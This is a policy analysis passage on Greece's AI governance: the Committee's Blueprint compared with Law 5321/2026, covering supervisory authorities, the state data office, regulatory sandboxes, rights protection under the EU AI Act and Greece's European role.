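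Its complaint about the sector regulators is harder to answer. Under the bill, the Labour Inspectorate, the Bank of Greece, the Competition Commission and others had to tell the HDPA about high-risk systems they came across, but they had no supervisory role of their own, which wastes their expertise. For AI that banks use in lending, the EU AI Act makes the financial supervisor the default choice, though governments can choose another body if the two coordinate. The OKE wanted a National AI Supervisory Council to settle disagreements between authorities. A body of this kind is worth having because most serious AI cases will involve more than one area of law.

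The EU AI Act, which needs no Greek law to take effect, already lets regulators demand training data and, in some cases, source code. This makes the OKE's complaint that the bill gave them no power to audit algorithms less convincing. The greater risk is that nobody at the HDPA will have the skills to use what a company hands over. The Expertise Centre is supposed to help with this, but the OKE found that the bill gave it no budget of its own and no power to issue technical guidelines.

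### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company in Thessaloniki sells software that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it. A woman ranked near the bottom suspects that the software marks people down for career breaks, which would hurt mothers more than other applicants.

Under Law 5321/2026, the HDPA supervises both the software company and the supermarket chain, because hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The applicant complains to the HDPA through a single complaints system. The bill allowed 30 days for deciding which authority was responsible and 60 days for assessing the complaint. If another authority was responsible but failed to act, the HDPA could take over the case. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk rules. EETT would normally not be involved, because companies that sell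 hiring software assess their own compliance.

The Blueprint's design is less clear:

| | The Blueprint | Law 5321/2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the software? | NAIA | HDPA |
| Who handles a complaint about it? | Not specified | HDPA |
| Who can fine under the EU AI Act? | Not specified, but presumably NAIA | HDPA |
| Who can fine for misuse of personal data? | HDPA, with NAIA giving an opinion | HDPA |

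Under both designs, the applicant could also take a discrimination complaint to the Ombudsman. The law is simpler for her because one authority deals with both the software and her personal data. NAIA's advantage would have been staff hired for their knowledge of AI, if it had been able to recruit them.

The OKE uses hiring as an example of unclear responsibility, naming the HDPA, the Labour Inspectorate, the public employment service and the Ministry of Finance as possible supervisors. This overstates the problem under the EU AI Act, because the law assigns the listed high-risk uses to the HDPA. Responsibility is unclear when software ranks job applicants in a way that breaks both the Act and labour law. The bill had no procedure for a joint decision, so two authorities could investigate the same software and reach different conclusions.

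Until the Act's high-risk rules apply, the applicant would have to rely mainly on the GDPR and equality law. The HDPA's press release describes only the bans and the transparency rules as already in force. If the software were also supposed to read applicants' emotions from video interviews, she could also rely on the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, which has exceptions only for medical or safety reasons.

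### Planning and running the state's own AI

The Committee's other two bodies belong to flagship programme 1, on public data. Daskalakis and colleagues write that the state's data is scattered across ministries, with no effective common policy for managing it and no coordinated AI strategy. For example, a hospital system and a social insurance system may record the same person in different formats, and neither ministry has much reason to fix this for the other.

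Proposal 5.3 would put the Chief AI Strategy Officer in the Presidency of the Government, close to the Prime Minister, so that the Officer could deal with every ministry. The Data and AI Office would probably be in the Ministry of Digital Governance, which has more of the necessary technical staff. Data officers would link other ministries and public bodies to the Office.

Appendix II of the Blueprint sets out five tasks. The Officer would direct them and the Office would do the practical work:

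1. Make an inventory of the state's data, recording what each dataset contains, where it is and who looks after it, then check its quality and put it into common formats.
2. Write rules for data quality, ownership, privacy and security.
3. Decide who may use which data, with different levels of access for government, researchers, companies and the public.
4. Choose priorities for AI and find projects that ministries could share.
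5. Oversee all AI and data projects in government, including their budgets and timetables, and resolve conflicts between departments.

The order is sensible, because a ministry cannot share data that it does not know it has. The weakness is the Officer's lack of power. The Officer could "intervene" where necessary, but the Committee does not propose giving the Officer a veto over a ministry's project or control of its money. The Office would answer to a minister, so the Officer could not simply give it orders either. In practice the Officer's influence would depend on the Prime Minister's support, which could disappear after a reshuffle or an election.

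### What the Special Secretariat does

The Special Secretariat for AI and Data Governance is Greece's closest equivalent to the proposed Office. It sits in the ministry the Committee suggested and covers both data and AI. Under Law 5321/2026, it keeps a central register of the AI systems that public bodies use. According to PwC, each body must declare a system's purpose, technical features, data and risks, and must register systems already in use by 31 December 2026. The bill had set an earlier deadline of 31 October, and it made a specific official in each body, such as the head of IT, responsible for the entry. These officials could form the start of the network of data officers that the Committee wanted.

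But the register lists AI systems, while the Committee wanted an inventory of data. It will show which datasets existing software uses but will miss unused ones, such as a port authority's old traffic records. Flagship programme 1 most needs to find these unused datasets.

The register may also not be independent, because it belongs to a ministry that runs its own AI services. Under a 2022 law, the National Transparency Authority monitored transparency in the state's use of AI, but the bill repealed that part of the law. The OKE pointed out that the bill did not specify whether the public could see the register. The Special Secretariat should publish the main entries, with exceptions for security and trade secrets, because a register that only officials can read does little to hold them to account.

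The government does not appear to have appointed a Chief AI Strategy Officer. According to Carassava, the Special Secretariat coordinates the national AI strategy, so it has taken on part of the Officer's job as well as the Office's. Combining the two saves money and avoids rivalry, but a secretariat inside one ministry cannot easily overrule another ministry. The bill also abolished the coordinating committee for AI that the 2022 law had provided for. Hatzidakis, the deputy prime minister, is senior enough to settle disputes between ministries. But he is a politician with many other duties, and the Committee wanted an expert in AI and data.

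### The government's priorities in November 2026

In Dublin on 13 November, Prime Minister Mitsotakis said he wanted all civil servants to be familiar with AI within three to four years and wanted to use it to speed up and simplify public procurement (Cretalive, *Μητσοτάκης από Δουβλίνο*, 2026). Eleven days later, Hatzidakis presented his four priorities for AI at a conference held by the accounting firm Grant Thornton. He called for rapid and systematic use of AI in the public and private sectors (Κομνηνού, *Χατζηδάκης στο συνέδριο της Grant Thornton*, 2026). His plans covered health, justice, public procurement, support for businesses and possible new exports (Δελημήτρου, *Ο Χατζηδάκης παρουσίασε τους 4 άξονες για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, 2026).

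Hatzidakis wants every civil servant trained to use basic AI tools. *Σχέδιο για εκπαίδευση όλων των δημοσίων υπαλλήλων στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Δούνης, 2026) reports that the Interior Ministry's work on this was entering a new phase by early December. Basic training should help officials with everyday work such as drafting and summarising. But it will not give the HDPA the engineers it lacks or teach ministry officials to judge whether a supplier's system is good, so the government also needs a smaller, more demanding programme for specialists.

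Health, justice and procurement will also come under very different levels of supervision. The EU AI Act treats software that helps judges interpret and apply the law as high-risk, along with systems that triage emergency patients, but it does not list procurement. A ministry could therefore use AI to compare bids for a large contract without most of the Act's duties applying, and the HDPA would have little to enforce beyond data protection. The main check would be the system's entry in the Special Secretariat's register, which a losing bidder could use only if the entry were public.

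## Safety, rights and Greece's part in European AI rules

The Committee considers AI safe if it respects people's rights, works reliably and does not weaken democracy. The Blueprint offers sensible advice on these everyday risks but almost none on the dangers of the most capable models. Its regulatory proposals also have competing aims, since the Committee suspects that the EU AI Act protects rights too weakly but wants Greece to apply it in a way that attracts companies.

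### Eight principles and three harms

Daskalakis and colleagues want eight principles to govern the national strategy:

- Human dignity: AI should respect people's autonomy and basic rights.
- Human flourishing: AI should help people develop their abilities, and not replace them merely to cut costs.
- Pluralism: policy should weigh rights, prosperity, the environment, safety and national security together.
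- Participation: citizens should have access to AI training and tools, and a say in how the state governs the technology.
- Transparency: the people concerned should be able to understand how a system reaches its decisions.
- Oversight: checks, including human ones, should suit the system and its use.
- Adaptability: rules should change with the technology but stay predictable.
- International cooperation: Greece should work through the EU, the United Nations and the OECD.

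The Committee lists safety as one of several considerations under pluralism, not as one of its eight principles. It tells policymakers to resolve conflicts between principles, but it does not rank the principles or suggest a method. For example, a model that finds tumours more accurately than doctors would make patients safer, but would fail on transparency if its results could not be explained.

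The Blueprint's introduction names three risks, all gradual harms to society: greater inequality, social division and the erosion of democracy. In it, Daskalakis and colleagues also call the strategy "of existential importance to Greece" because they want the country to be ready for the economic opportunities. "Existential" here describes the strategy's value, although in debates about AI the word often refers to human extinction.

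### Democracy and false information

In Proposal 5.5, the Committee warns that fabricated videos, false stories and political messages tailored to individuals could distort an election, but it adds that AI could also help large numbers of people take part in decisions. Its example is Pol.is, which Taiwan has used. Participants vote on each other's short statements, and the software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements win support across the groups. The Committee suggests using AI in citizens' assemblies and in consultations on bills. The two-week consultation on Greece's AI bill in 2026 would have been a good trial, provided participants had to log in, because AI also makes it easy to flood a consultation with fake opinions.

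Proposal 5.6 would regulate AI-generated falsehoods. The Committee says the risk has reached "unprecedented levels" but also asks for research into how serious it is. The request is sounder, because the proposal gives no figures to support the claim. The Committee also wants the broadcasting council to gain technical expertise and the media to help regulate themselves. These measures would do little about social media, where much false content spreads and where the European Commission supervises the largest platforms.

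The proposal also relies on bodies that Greece has not created. The Committee wanted NAIA, the Chief AI Strategy Officer and the global observatory for democracy to coordinate the work. Law 5321/2026, which the Hellenic Parliament passed on 16 July 2026, provides for an AI Observatory, but its task is to monitor the national AI strategy, whereas the Committee wanted an observatory of elections and public debate.

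Article 23 of the law makes one direct contribution by banning the removal of the labels that the EU AI Act requires on deepfakes. This should deter people from removing the label from a satirical video and presenting the video as real, but it will not stop someone who sets out to deceive voters and never labels the video.

### Work and copyright

Proposal 5.7 starts from an estimate that AI will affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and that about half of those, or about 30% of all jobs, will face lower demand, lower wages or job losses. Elsewhere the Committee cites a forecast from Google's study of Greece that AI will partly or fully displace 6% of jobs. The figures measure different things, since a job can pay less without disappearing, but the Committee doesn't reconcile them. Retraining, the Committee's main remedy, might be enough if 6% of jobs were displaced, but if 30% of workers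 faced worse prospects, the government would also have to consider income support.

The Committee wants labour law to cover platforms that hire and manage workers automatically. Law 4961/2022 already requires employers to tell staff when AI affects recruitment or working conditions, and public bodies to assess the impact of their algorithms, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The proposal doesn't mention these duties, and it would have been stronger if the Committee had first found out whether employers were complying with them.

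In the same proposal, the Committee asks for copyright rules on which works developers may use to train AI, how they should pay for them and how authors can opt out, but it doesn't suggest what the rules should be. Greece has limited freedom here because a 2019 EU directive already lets copyright holders opt out of most commercial text and data mining. The government could do more through the licences for the proposed Greek Data Space, whose terms it would help set.

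### Security and fallback plans

The most practical safety advice is in Appendix I, a set of twelve guidelines for AI projects. It recommends that government systems have several layers of defence, such as firewalls, encryption and access controls, and that specialists regularly try to break in. The models also need protection, because an attacker can corrupt the training data ("data poisoning"), design an input that causes a mistake (an "adversarial example") or extract confidential information.

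Under the guidelines, a trained person should also be able to override every automated system. If software wrongly stopped a disabled man's benefit, for example, he could appeal to a qualified official, and the agency would report publicly on how quickly such reviews take place and how they end. In sensitive areas such as criminal justice, employment, education and health, a human should be involved in every significant decision. Ministries could adopt all this without a new law, but until they do, people could not rely on it in court.

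### The dangers the Blueprint leaves out

The Blueprint does not discuss humans losing control of AI systems, or people using AI to cause mass casualties, for example with a biological weapon. It also does not propose testing the most capable models for such dangers. The phrase "systemic risk" appears once, undefined, in a passage on sandboxes. The defence section comes closest to a testing plan. It recommends safety tests for pilot projects, but the concerns it lists are privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability.

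This omission is defensible, because no Greek company builds frontier models and the EU AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models. A national committee with thirteen months to work could reasonably concentrate on hospitals, schools and ministries.

But Greek hospitals and ministries will use these models, and Greece has a vote on EU rules about them. The Committee also knew enough to address the subject. One member, John Tasioulas, had argued a year earlier that the EU should automatically treat foundation models, the large models that developers build other products on, as high-risk. In *The EU's AI Act at a Crossroads for Rights*, Tasioulas and Green (2023) listed physical security among the rights at stake and pointed out that a flaw in a foundation model could spread to every product built on it. The Blueprint cites their article but not this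 argument. By September 2026 the Committee's former chair, Daskalakis, was discussing the subject too. The headline of Zachioti's HuffPost Greece article on him refers to the danger of humans losing control.

The Committee recommends high standards for the AI that the government buys. It could also have recommended requiring suppliers of the most capable models to hand over their safety test results, which would have been useful and taken Greece little effort.

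The gap in defence is harder to excuse. Daskalakis and colleagues recommend using AI to protect borders, identify threats and evaluate intelligence, but propose no rule on human control over the use of force. The EU AI Act does not fill this gap, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

### How sandboxes and safe harbours work

The Committee wants sandboxes and safe harbours in fields such as shipping, civil protection, green energy and border control. In a sandbox, a regulator supervises the test. A safe harbour, as the Committee defines it, protects a developer from liability for testing in the real world.

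Suppose that a start-up in Piraeus has software that ranks emergency calls during wildfires, which the EU AI Act treats as a high-risk use. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a sandbox would work like this:

1. The start-up applies, and agrees a plan with the authority covering what it will test, for how long and with what safeguards.
2. It trains the software on past calls, and the authority's staff point out legal problems.
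3. If the plan allows, it tests the software in a real control room, where dispatchers might see the ranking but still make the decisions.
4. The authority can stop the test if it finds a serious risk that the start-up cannot reduce.
5. At the end, the authority writes a report, which the start-up can use as evidence when it seeks approval to sell the software.

A start-up that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not face fines under the Act for breaches during the test. It remains liable for damage, so if a bad ranking delays a fire engine and a house burns down, the owner can still sue.

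The Act also allows tests of listed high-risk systems outside a sandbox, and Article 13 of Law 5321/2026 covers these tests. The tester needs approval for its plan, normally has six months and must usually obtain informed consent from the people involved. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Getting informed consent from someone reporting a fire would be impractical, so the Piraeus start-up would do better to test inside the sandbox.

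The Act makes companies that test outside a sandbox liable for any damage they cause. The Committee is mistaken about this second route, because Daskalakis and colleagues write that the Act calls for safe harbours that "indemnify" these companies. The conditions the Committee suggests, such as consent and reversible decisions, resemble the Act's conditions for running a test at all, and meeting them does not remove liability. Greece could still set up a public fund to compensate people harmed by a test. This would protect both those people and the companies, but taxpayers would carry the risk.

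The law's sandbox differs from the Committee's plan in several ways:

| | The Blueprint | Law 5321/2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How many sandboxes? | Several, each for one field | One national sandbox |
| Who may enter? | Companies and researchers, including AI Factory members | Mainly start-ups and small and medium-sized companies |
| Who runs it? | Data and AI Office, with NAIA supervising | HDPA and EETT |
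| What protection does a tester get? | Not specified for sandboxes; protection from liability in safe harbours | Protection from fines under the Act, but not from liability for damage |

The entry on who may use the law's sandbox is based on Euro2day's *Bill on the Implementation of the AI Act in Greece*, which describes the bill before Parliament passed it. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *Legal Framework* page is the source for the two regulators' joint role. Having independent regulators run the sandbox improves on the Blueprint, which would have given that job to the Data and AI Office while the office was also building AI for the government.

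Resources are the law's weak point. The sandbox relies on EETT's Expertise Centre for resources and for technical and administrative support, but the bill did not give the Centre a budget. The Centre can hire outside experts, but the law caps each expert's annual pay at the limit for public contracts awarded without a tender, which may not attract good AI engineers.

Sandboxes for financial companies in other countries show what else could go wrong. *Η Ελλάδα απέναντι στην πρόκληση του AI Act* (Κρητικός, 2026) reports that critics in the United Kingdom complained that small companies had limited access and that the selection of participants was opaque. In Singapore, some companies used the sandbox mainly for publicity, and the entry conditions became stricter. Κρητικός, a researcher at the Greek think tank ELIAMEP, also warns that powerful companies may gain too much influence over the regulator,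 and that some products that do well under supervision struggle in the open market.

Undue influence is a real risk in Greece because the HDPA will help companies in the sandbox and later police them. The HDPA and EETT should publish their selection criteria and the results of every test, including the failures. They should also be wary of tests in migration and border control, one of the Committee's chosen fields, because an asylum seeker who fears that refusing will count against him cannot freely agree to take part.

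### Business-friendly rules and weak protection of rights

In Proposal 5.4, the Committee asks the government to bring Greek law into line with the EU AI Act and to use whatever discretion the Act leaves. It calls this especially important because the Act may have "structural limitations" in protecting fundamental rights. In the same proposal, it repeats the aim of Proposal 3.10, to put Greece at the "more business-friendly end" of local regulation. The Committee argues that Greece should compete through its rules because it cannot match larger countries' subsidies or markets.

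On rights, Tasioulas and Green object that the Act decides which systems are high-risk mainly from a list of uses, although serious discrimination can occur anywhere. The list includes software that sets priorities for emergency medical help, but not software that a family doctor uses to rank requests for routine appointments, even if it systematically puts women or ethnic minorities last. It also omits software that keeps minority children out of a leisure centre. The Commission can add uses to the list, but only within areas that the Act already names.

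The argument is strong, but the discrimination in its examples is generally illegal under equality law, whatever the Act's list contains. The patients lose a preventive safeguard, because the developer has no duty under the Act's high-risk rules to check for bias before selling the software.

In December 2023, before the EU had agreed the final text of the Act, Tasioulas and Green proposed adding the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines to it, either as an article or in the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles. The final text mentions the guidelines in a recital but describes them as non-binding, so the gap remains. In *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*, Amnesty International also criticises the Act for many missed opportunities, and Gauci (2025), in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, describes it as risk management in the language of rights.

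The strongest argument that the Committee's two aims are compatible is that Greece can make the Act's duties easier to follow but cannot reduce them. A small company that gets a clear answer from one office, as Proposal 3.11 recommends, is more likely to comply than one that has to guess. Naming authorities quickly also helps the public. Until Greece named them, companies lacked guidance and citizens had nowhere to complain under the Act.

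The best argument that business-friendly rules conflict with stronger protections starts with the Committee's own wording. In Proposal 3.10, the Committee contrasts a business-friendly approach with "a more stringent regulatory stance", so the proposal is about strictness as well as clarity. The Committee also asks for flexibility, which can make rules less clear by giving the regulator more room to make exceptions. Greece also decides how many inspectors the HDPA has, and the Act lets member states protect workers more strongly and restrict some uses of facial recognition further. In each case, more protection would mean more work or less freedom for some users of AI.

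Protecting rights and attracting business are compatible aims on guidance and speed, but they conflict on enforcement and labour law. The Committee should have stated which aim takes priority when they conflict. Rights should come first, because a company can recover from a slow approval more easily than a worker can recover from an unfair dismissal. Weak enforcement would also be a poor way to attract business, since a company selling across the EU must satisfy regulators in other countries too and gains little from a lenient one in Athens.

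### Greece's part in Europe

The Committee hoped that Greece's AI regulator would become a model for the rest of Europe. With no NAIA, that role falls to the HDPA. Its single system for complaints may be worth copying, but other countries will judge the HDPA by the quality of its decisions.

The Committee also wanted Greece to apply the Act quickly. It compared this with the EU's recovery fund, claiming that Greece secured a larger share of the money by submitting its plan first. The comparison is weak because the EU set each country's maximum grant by a formula. Greece ended up missing the EU's deadline for the Act. Being among the first to finish may still help Greece's reputation, but there is little sign yet that it has attracted companies.

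Proposal 5.4 suggests "timely ratification" of the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and Council of Europe (2026) describes the treaty as the first legally binding one of its kind. As of October 2026, Greece had neither signed nor ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The database lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it takes effect.

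None of the EU's 27 member states appears separately on the list, which suggests that they are leaving the matter to the EU. Greece's absence therefore probably does not reflect a lack of interest. Once the treaty is in force, the EU's ratification should bind Greece too, in the areas that EU law covers. Greece did ratify the Council of Europe's updated data protection convention, where the choice was its own. Zepos & Yannopoulos' *Greece strengthens data protection framework* reports that it did so through Law 5169/2025. This was not early, because the convention had been open for signature since 2018.

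The treaty would also do little about the weakness Tasioulas and Green identified, because the EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the EU AI Act. A family doctor's appointment software would therefore face much the same rules as before. To change those rules, Greece has to persuade other governments. It has a seat on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act, and it will chair meetings of EU ministers in the second half of 2027.
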